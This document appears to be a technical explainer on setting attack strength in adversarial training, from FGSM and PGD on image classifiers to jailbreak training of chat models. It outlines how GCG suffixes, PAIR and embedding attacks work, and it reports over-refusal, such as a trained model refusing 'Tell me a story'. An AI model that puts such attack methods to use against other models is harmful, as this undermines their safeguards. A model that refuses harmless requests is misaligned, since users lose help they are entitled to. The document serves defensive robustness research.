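# Setting attack strength per example in adversarial training of language models

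## What attack strength means and how it can be set

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model more robust by attacking it while it learns. An attack alters the model's inputs to make it fail, and the trainer then updates the model to handle the altered inputs correctly. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers, which can make confident errors after a change too small for a person to notice. Developers now also apply it to chat models, where the failure is usually a harmful answer and the attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded or altered to get past the model's training to refuse.

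Adversarial training requires choosing how strong the attack should be. A weak attack misses failures, while a strong one takes more computation and can make the model worse at its ordinary work, for instance by teaching a chat model to refuse harmless requests. The trainer must also decide whether to use the same strength for every training example, since attacks succeed almost at once on some examples and fail on others even with all the computation available.

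### The training objective

An early practical version came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network on clean and attacked images of handwritten digits in equal weight, and kept regenerating the attacked images against the current version of the network. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on a single min-max objective:

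$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input from the dataset D, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to lower the average loss under attack. In practice, the trainer attacks each example in a batch, updates the model on the results, and then attacks the next batch using the updated model.

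Because no practical attack finds the true maximum, "strength" can mean either the size of S, which limits what the attacker can do, or how thoroughly the attack searches S for the worst case. The formula, taken literally, implies using the most thorough search available, and Mądry and colleagues recommended the strongest possible adversary. But they also found that small networks trained against a strong attack learned nothing useful and predicted the same class for every image.

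The training objective is different for chat models. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for the change that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The update then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations. The method in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) already included such a term, which Xhonneux and colleagues say was needed to keep the model from refusing everything.

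### The main attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the model's answer worse. It then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in its bad direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

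The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make. FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one step, but training on it alone risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's resistance to stronger attacks suddenly collapses.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the input back inside the radius if it has left. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using seven PGD steps and a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks used the same radius, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from better search.

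Text does not allow such small changes, because a prompt consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) instead appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that it optimises one swap at a time. It uses gradients to find promising replacements, tests them on the model, and keeps those that make the harmful answer more likely. This is slow, and Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters.

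Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker rewrites the request, sends it to the target and revises it over repeated queries. The resulting prompt is in ordinary language, whereas GCG typically leaves the request intact and adds a string of gibberish. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between attacks that rephrase a whole prompt and attacks that modify particular tokens.

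Attacking a model's embeddings takes less computation than searching for adversarial text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can perturb those vectors with PGD, as it would perturb pixels. Training against such perturbations is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Xhonneux and colleagues counted 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model for each embedding attack, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for a GCG attack in the training method of Mazeika and colleagues. Saving computation is still the usual reason for working with embeddings, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the same reason. However, the perturbed vectors need not match anything a user could type, so the method depends on resistance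 carrying over to attacks in words.

### Stronger attacks and harder prompts

Each of these attacks has its own settings. FGSM has only the radius, while PGD also has the number of steps and the number of random restarts. GCG has suffix length and the number of search steps, and PAIR has the number of queries it may send. These settings can't be converted into one another, and researchers differ on which to use even for the same attack. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the embedding radius between 0.05 and 0.1, scaled to the average size of the model's embeddings, and ran 10 steps. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits the attack only by the number of steps, which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

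Some researchers instead measure strength by the share of attacks that succeed. This measure applies to any attack, but it depends on the model as well as the attack. In Mądry and colleagues' digit experiments, FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while a network trained on PGD attacks still scored 95.6% against FGSM with the same radius.

A trainer can also make training harder without changing the attack, by picking requests that the model is worse at refusing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a base harmful prompt, which expresses what the attacker wants, and the jailbreak, which is a transformation applied to that prompt, such as adding a suffix or encoding the text. Using more search steps or a longer suffix changes the transformation, whereas replacing a request the model always refuses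 with one it sometimes answers changes the base prompt. The choice of base prompt can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. When Mazeika and colleagues ran their attacks on several kinds of request, success was considerably higher on those that came with a supporting passage of context than on the set as a whole.

This distinction is easy to miss in studies of "adaptive" adversarial training for language models, because many of them select prompts or adjust the attack between rounds without tuning its strength for each example.

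### Fixed, ramped and per-example strength

A fixed schedule gives every example the same attack strength throughout training. The standard case is the seven-step PGD of Mądry and colleagues. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes Mądry and colleagues' method as the benchmark that most later work followed.

A ramped schedule changes the attack strength during training, equally for all examples. In their survey, Bai and colleagues trace this approach to curriculum adversarial training, a 2018 method that begins with few PGD steps and adds more as the model learns to resist the current attack. The timing of each increase depends on the model's overall accuracy rather than its results on individual images.

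A per-example rule adjusts training according to how the model does on each example. Friendly adversarial training, from 2020, stops the PGD search early and trains on altered images that lie close to the model's decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another. A rule can also keep the attack unchanged and select which examples to train on. For a chat model, it might train more often on prompts with a high harmful rate, the share of the model's sampled answers to a prompt that a judge finds harmful.

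Both departures from a fixed schedule abandon the literal objective, since they sometimes train the model on an attack weaker than the worst one available. The argument for doing so is that the worst-case attack may be a poor training example. The friendly adversarial training paper reports that strong attacks can push an image far across the decision boundary, close to natural images on the other side, and Bai and colleagues connect this with overfitting to attacked examples. They also report that curriculum methods improve accuracy on clean images and shorten training. Training could be shorter simply because weaker early attacks take less computation, even if matching strength to the model has no benefit, so a fair comparison depends on how much computation each arm uses.

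### An invented example

In a made-up example, a trainer has three harmful prompts and a token-search attack. The attack gets a harmful answer from the model after 5 search steps on prompt A, after 60 on prompt B, and never on prompt C. Training makes eight passes over the prompts, and each attack starts from scratch. For simplicity, the number of steps each prompt needs stays the same throughout training. The ramp uses 10 steps on the first pass, 20 on the second, and so on up to 80. The "stop at first success" rule ends each search as soon as the model gives a harmful answer, with a limit of 80 steps so that the search on prompt C ends.

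| Rule | Successful attacks on A | Successful attacks on B | Successful attacks on C | Total search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 20 steps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Ramp, 10 to 80 steps | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Stop at first success, limit 80 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1,160 |
| Fixed, 60 steps | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1,440 |

If every prompt gets 20 steps, no attack on prompt B succeeds during training. The model trains on eight successful attacks, all on prompt A, and sixteen unsuccessful ones, which may still be useful if they made the harmful answer more likely. The search on prompt A also continues for 15 steps after it succeeds, so the model trains on a more damaging attack than was needed to make it fail.

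The ramp uses enough steps for prompt B only on its last three passes. On those passes it also uses 60 to 80 steps on prompt A, where 5 would be enough.

Stopping at first success finds a successful attack on prompt B in every pass and trains on the mildest successful version of each attack. It uses 640 of its 1,160 steps on prompt C without finding a successful attack. A lower step limit would avoid most of those steps, but any limit under 60 would also miss the attacks on prompt B.

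The stopping rule looks far better than the 20-step schedule, but it also uses more than twice as many steps. The fixed 60-step schedule is a fairer comparison because it finds exactly as many successful attacks as the stopping rule. The rule uses about a fifth fewer steps than that schedule, and the reduction comes entirely from prompt A. A fixed schedule with the same total number of steps as the stopping rule would get about 48 steps per attack, too few to break prompt B even once.

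In real training, the number of attack steps needed to make the model fail on a given prompt changes. If prompt A comes to need 30 steps, the 20-step schedule no longer finds any failures, while an attack that uses the stopping rule keeps searching. This is the strongest argument for adapting strength to the example, but it depends on the model improving unevenly across prompts. If all the prompts became harder to break at about the same pace, a well-chosen ramp would work nearly as well.

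### Measuring success and refusal

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked examples on which the model fails, so a lower rate means a more robust model. For a chat model, Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of attack prompts whose answers a classifier marks as showing the harmful behaviour.

Small choices in how attack success rate (ASR) is measured can change it substantially. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Mazeika and colleagues showed that under this kind of phrase matching, the length of the answer alone could shift ASR by up to 30%. An attack that gets twenty tries and needs one success will also score higher than the same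 attack with a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities validly. Comparing two training schedules therefore requires testing both models on the same base prompts, with the same attacks, number of tries and judge.

Even a well-measured ASR doesn't capture overrefusal, which is refusing harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a model would be harmless but completely useless. Overrefusal often happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one.

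XSTest checks whether models refuse safe questions. It has 250 of them in ten categories, including "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and questions about weapons in video games. Another 200 unsafe questions, worded similarly to the safe ones, help identify models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues graded the answers by hand and separated full from partial refusals. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%.

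Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that by 2024 XSTest had become too easy for the best models. To build a larger test, they had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, and three others vote on whether the results were safe. The test contains 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused, so its refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would see, but the ranking points to a real trade-off. When Cui and colleagues added jailbreak defences to two of the models, most increased both kinds of refusal.

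Adversarial training can have the same effect. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG refused the request "Tell me a story". Common benchmarks had missed the problem because they test models without chat formatting, and this model refused far less often without it. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that CAT reduced the ASR of GCG from 39% to 4%, but also reduced compliance on XSTest from 66% to 46%. For an attack not used in training, in which another language model writes prompts to fit a given harmful answer, ASR fell only from 98% to 88%.

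## Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks

Early attempts to save computation by training on FGSM often produced models with no resistance to PGD. The cause was catastrophic overfitting, which can happen within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). This failure shows that a training attack can be too weak even when it uses the whole perturbation radius. It led to a rule that gives each image its own step size.

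### Discovery of the collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the collapse and found a partial remedy. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 (all radii and step sizes here use the 0–255 pixel scale). When each attack started from the unaltered image, the final model classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting each attack from a random point inside the radius, now called FGSM-RS, raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%. Lengthening the step from 8 to 10 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16 reduced it to zero. Training on seven-step PGD gave 50.69% and took 69 minutes instead of 12.

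In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested Wong and colleagues' suspicion that the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. They forced PGD to change every pixel by the full radius, which removes most of the variety. Training on this restricted attack gave 50.64% PGD accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not what mattered. The random start also only delayed the failure to larger radii. Plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6 and FGSM-RS up to 9, but at 10 FGSM-RS also ended with 0% accuracy.

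### The collapse step by step

In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, with a radius of 8, the model collapsed around epoch 23. Its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The timing varies between set-ups. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, used the same radius and a similar network, and their model collapsed around epoch 13.

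Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report an FGSM-RS run that also failed in epoch 13. The table compares the run's most robust checkpoint with its final model. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks for testing.

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
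| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

By the end, FGSM lowered the model's accuracy by only about four points. Anyone tracking only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would have thought the model was improving.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed the collapse batch by batch in models trained on plain FGSM. The first sign was that FGSM and PGD began to push images in different directions. The cosine between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD accuracy then dropped from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. From then on, FGSM did almost no damage, so the model was effectively training on clean images.

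The training loss barely reflected the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly from an average of the model's recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while PGD accuracy fell by about three quarters. Minimizing the loss therefore put almost no pressure on the model to recover its robustness. A weak test also failed to reveal the collapse, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as it happened.

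Of the validation images that the model had classified correctly under PGD, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that failed early tended to start with only a narrow lead for the correct class. The order in which images failed was moderately similar in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so it depends partly on the images themselves.

### Local linearity

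FGSM relies on the worst direction at its starting point staying the worst one all the way to the edge of the radius. This is exactly right if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is constant within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

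Here η is random noise of up to ε per pixel. The alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the radius, and close to 0 if the gradient at the image is unrelated to the gradient nearby. The alignment dropped sharply when the FGSM-trained model collapsed.

A model can resist FGSM without becoming robust if its loss curves so that a full step overshoots the perturbations that would fool it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this pattern in collapsed models. A new decision boundary had appeared along the FGSM direction, and small steps in that direction fooled the model more often than full-sized ones.

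Andriushchenko and Flammarion used local linearity to explain the effect of the random start. The random start shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. In support, they trained with plain FGSM, without a random start, at a step size of 7 and got 45.35% PGD accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS. Both figures come from runs stopped before any collapse.

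However, perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli changed FGSM-RS so that it no longer clipped perturbations back inside the radius, which can only make them longer. PGD accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest radius at which training didn't collapse rose from 8 to 11. Local linearity explains why FGSM stops working once the loss has become curved, but not why training makes it curved.

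### Planting features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the training images. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The pattern v(y) depends only on the label y, and β sets how much it changes each pixel. A classifier can learn the patterns easily, but an attacker can cancel them if the radius is large enough.

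On unmodified images, FGSM training with a radius of 4 or 6 did not collapse. When the images contained planted patterns, the result depended on the patterns' strength, β. Patterns much weaker than the radius made little difference, while much stronger ones made the model highly robust because the attacker could not erase them. When β was close to the radius, the model collapsed and its PGD accuracy fell to zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced the same collapse on several other datasets and with a larger network.

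Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then tested what the model relied on, using a pattern strength of 8 and a radius of 6. Before the collapse, around epoch 8, the model used both the patterns and the original content of the images. Afterwards it did poorly on images without patterns and on images carrying another class's pattern, so it now relied on the patterns alone. They conclude that the collapse is a shortcut. The model would need both kinds of information to resist a real attack, but once it has made FGSM harmless, it can do well with just the easy patterns.

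Experiments with planted patterns show that such features are enough to cause a collapse, but not that they cause it in ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence from unmodified images, where they found that a collapsed model's FGSM perturbations contain a pattern typical of the image's class, which the model can use to identify the class. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a particular answer. When they added a loss term based on the distance between each perturbation and the average for its class, FGSM-RS did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

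### A step size for each image

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) investigated which training images set off the collapse. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average gradient norm over a training run that had not collapsed. The gradient norm measures how sharply the loss responds to small changes in an image. They then trained a new model with a step size of 14, large enough to cause a collapse. The loss became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest average gradient norms.

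In a further experiment, separate models were trained on images with large gradient norms and on images with small ones, with the same number of updates for each. None collapsed with a step of 10. As the step grew longer, the models trained on images with large norms collapsed first.

Adversarial training with adaptive step size (ATAS) therefore takes shorter steps on images with larger gradients. For image i in epoch j, it updates a running average v of the squared gradient norm and uses that to set the step α:

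$$v_i^{\,j} = \rho\, v_i^{\,j-1} + (1-\rho)\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i^{\,j-1}, y_i)\big\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i^{\,j} = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i^{\,j}}}$$

The attack on each image starts from the perturbed image of the previous epoch, x_{j−1}. The constant ρ, set to 0.5, controls how quickly earlier epochs lose weight in the average gradient norm, while γ and c set the range of step sizes. On CIFAR-10, c was 0.01 and the maximum step was 16. An image with an average gradient norm of 0.01 would get a step of 8, and one with a norm of 0.03 a step of 4. All images share the same radius, unlike in methods that set one per image. The attack computes the gradient anyway, so the rule adds almost no computation.

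Huang and colleagues compared ATAS with ATTA, an existing method that differs only in using a fixed step size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with a radius of 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | ATTA (fixed step) | ATAS (adaptive step) | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
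| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 24.42% | 25.03% | 27.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36.08% | 37.25% | not run |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.00% | 46.01% | not run |

The adaptive step gained between 0.6 and 2.9 points for about the same training time. PGD training on CIFAR-10 took four to five times as long. Accuracy on clean images is a rough counterpart to refusal counts in language models. ATAS lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.7 points on the CIFAR datasets, except for a negligible gain in one case, and raised it by more than two points on ImageNet. AutoAttack includes methods not used in training, one of them gradient-free, but all of them stay within the same radius.

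The comparison is fair in computation, since both methods compute one attack gradient per image in each epoch. It does not fully isolate the effect of matching the step to the image, because ATTA used its default step size and some of the gain could come from a longer average step. ATTA had not collapsed in these runs, so avoiding collapse does not explain the gain.

On the WideResNet, FGSM-RS collapsed with a fixed step but not with adaptive steps. The adaptive steps averaged 10.8, compared with 8 for the fixed step, so shorter steps overall can't explain the result. Huang and colleagues also proved that a close variant of ATAS has a better convergence guarantee than a fixed step, especially when a few images have very large gradients. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the image, but neural networks don't meet these conditions.

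### Noise and other remedies

*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which prevents many collapses without adapting to individual images. It adds random noise from a range wider than the radius, typically twice as wide, then takes one step the length of the radius without clipping the result. A pixel can therefore change by up to three times the radius, so the method's success is further evidence that long perturbations alone do not cause the collapse.

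*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8, N-FGSM reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.09% for FGSM-RS. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.41 points for N-FGSM and 5.33 for FGSM-RS. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM. These scores understate the danger of collapse because Pan and Yao tested each run's most robust checkpoint, and a model that collapsed later could still score well.

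In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that N-FGSM remained prone to collapse at larger radii, and they point to explicit penalties on non-linearity as a further safeguard. One such penalty is GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to keep gradient alignment high. It prevented collapse in their tests even at large radii, but it is slow. In Pan and Yao's benchmark it took nearly three times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, and longer than PGD training on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet.

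It is unclear whether ATAS or N-FGSM is better. Pan and Yao did not test ATAS, and Huang and colleagues did not use N-FGSM as a baseline. The two papers' scores aren't comparable because Pan and Yao also averaged weights, softened labels, and picked the best checkpoint, while Huang and colleagues tested the final model.

Pan's more recent method repairs the model instead of changing the attack. It keeps a running average of the weights and resets the model to that average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan's one-step training collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none of the four with it. With the reset, average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training, with about half the computation.

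The results depend heavily on when the reset happens. Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch in one run, which ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The method also fails with plain FGSM, because the averaged weights then drift towards collapse too. Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

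### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects training on multi-step attacks. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines over many epochs, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In a catastrophic collapse, the model loses its resistance to PGD even on the training images.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models with fixed attack radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8. At a radius of 8, accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 47.8% to 42.5% by the end of training. The decline was smaller at lower radii and fairly slight at 2.

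They report that the problem eases at still larger radii, with drops of 4.6 points at 12 and 3.2 at 16, compared with 5.3 at 8. But the models trained at those larger radii were also less robust at their best. The drop was between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy in all three cases, so it shrank mostly because the best accuracy was lower.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a model rule out other classes under attack, but they also raise the score of a wrong class. Late in training, the model can lower its training loss by relying on them less, and the pressure to do so increases with the attack radius. At a radius of 8, their measure of shared-feature use fell from 25.6 in the best model to 9.0 in the final one. It was 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse, so the two problems may be related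 even though they develop at different speeds.

### Whether language models collapse in this way

Two arXiv searches found no test for catastrophic overfitting in language models trained on embedding or hidden-state attacks. The closest work, including the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses several attack steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* trains text classifiers with eight PGD steps on their hidden states, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a similar method for chat models with 16 steps. In image classifiers, training with enough steps avoids catastrophic overfitting, so these set-ups are weak evidence of what a one-step attack would do to a language model.

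The question matters in practice because the eight attack steps in the text-classifier method account for about two thirds of its computation, which gives developers a reason to use fewer. A direct test would be to train a model on one-step attacks and regularly check it against many-step attacks of the same size.

A language model that resists the attack it was trained on but fails against another kind may have failed to generalise rather than collapsed. Hu and colleagues trained a model on embedding attacks, and it still failed against most prompts written by another language model. It had never been robust to those prompts, so this was a failure to generalise.

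## A separate perturbation limit for each image

While ATAS varies only the step size, other per-example rules give each image its own perturbation radius.

### The argument from distance to the boundary

An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, meaning the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that no single perturbation radius suits every margin. In their example, a change of 8 per pixel can make a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird look like a deer (radii here use the 0–255 pixel scale unless otherwise stated). A model that answers "bird" everywhere within that radius will get some real deer wrong. Other photographs still clearly show the same animal after much larger changes, so a radius of 8 is needlessly small for them.

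*CAT: Customized Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a toy dataset of two groups of points that a straight line could separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 found nearly the best line. With a radius of 4, no line could satisfy every point, so training sacrificed some and produced a badly placed boundary.

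Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed in *MMA Training* that training with a fixed radius raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the radius is smaller than that margin. With a larger radius, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. They tracked the margins of 500 training images, measured as Euclidean distances. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under their own method.

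An image may have a small margin because it is ambiguous, in which case a large radius will always be wrong for it. A clear image may also have a small margin if the model is not yet good enough, but then a small radius is right only until the model improves. Checking only whether an attack succeeded is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Instance adaptive adversarial training

Balaji and colleagues' method, instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), stores a radius for every training image and revises it once per epoch. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

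1. During a warm-up of five or ten epochs, depending on the network, train on ten-step PGD attacks with a radius of 8 for every image.
2. After the warm-up, look up the image's stored radius r and attack the image with a radius of r + 1.9. If the model still classifies it correctly, propose r + 1.9.
3. If that attack succeeds, try again with a radius of r. If the model resists, propose r.
4. If the second attack also succeeds, propose r − 1.9 without testing it.
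5. Move the stored radius a tenth of the way towards the proposal.
6. Attack the image with the new radius and train on the result. If the model misclassifies even the unaltered image, train on the unaltered image instead.

The update in step 5 is

$$r_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,r + 0.1\,r_{\text{proposed}}$$

so the radius rises by 0.19, falls by 0.19 or stays the same. The warm-up is there because an untrained network guesses at random. Almost every attack would succeed, and the radii would shrink before the model had learned anything. Without it, a ResNet-18 network gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 3.1 points under a 1,000-step PGD attack.

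The table follows a hypothetical image after a ten-epoch warm-up. The second column gives the largest radius the model can withstand on this image, a value the algorithm has no direct access to.

| Epoch | Model withstands | Stored radius | Attack at r + 1.9 | Attack at r | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.0 | 8.00 | Succeeds at 9.90 | Succeeds at 8.00 | 7.81 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.81 | Succeeds at 9.71 | Succeeds at 7.81 | 7.62 |
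| 13 | 8.2 | 7.62 | Succeeds at 9.52 | Fails at 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 14 | 9.8 | 7.62 | Fails at 9.52 | Not run | 7.81 |

In epoch 11 the new radius is still larger than the model can withstand, so the model trains on an attack that fools it. By epoch 14 the radius is about two points smaller than it could be. The small steps smooth out chance results but make the rule slow. Even if every attack on an image succeeded, its radius would take 43 epochs to fall from 8 to zero.

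The average radius under IAAT settled at around 11, so the method is not simply a gentler form of training. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% but lowered its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 42.36% to 41.16%. With a larger WideResNet, clean accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% and accuracy under PGD from 44.84% to 46.54%, although two other tables in the same paper give 90.67% instead of 91.34%. Because a smaller fixed radius would also have improved clean accuracy, Balaji and colleagues trained comparison models at every whole-number radius from 1 to 8. IAAT achieved a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than any of them.

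Results were mixed on attacks and distortions not used in training. The WideResNet's accuracy on 19 kinds of image corruption rose from 77.99% to 83.13%, but its accuracy on attacks built against a separate copy of the model fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. On ImageNet, where the fixed radius was 16, IAAT raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71%. Accuracy also rose under attacks of radius 8, but fell from 35.82% to 22.72% under attacks of radius 16.

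The two methods did not use the same amount of compute. As written, the algorithm runs one or two attacks to choose the radius and another to produce the training example, while fixed-radius training runs only one attack.

### Margin maximisation

Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training (MMA) tries to enlarge each margin directly. It defines the margin d of an image x with label y as

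$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

To estimate an image's margin, the method runs PGD at the image's stored radius, then searches back and forth along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. Training on that point pushes the decision boundary away from the image. The method does not attack images whose margins exceed a chosen limit, d_max, or images the model already misclassifies.

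Ding and colleagues compared all three ways of setting strength on CIFAR-10. Their ramped schedule raised the radius from zero to its final value over 50 epochs. For robust accuracy, they counted an image as correct only if the model withstood every one of a large set of PGD attacks, including some built on other models.

| Training | Clean | Attack radius 8 | Attack radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
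| Fixed, 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Ramp to 8 | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% |
| Fixed, 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Ramp to 16 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% |
| Fixed, 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Ramp to 24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

At a radius of 24, fixed training failed completely, and adding the ramp made it work. MMA kept high clean accuracy while resisting attacks of radius 16 better than models trained at 8. It was also much less sensitive to its main setting. But at radius 8, it was less than a point ahead of fixed training.

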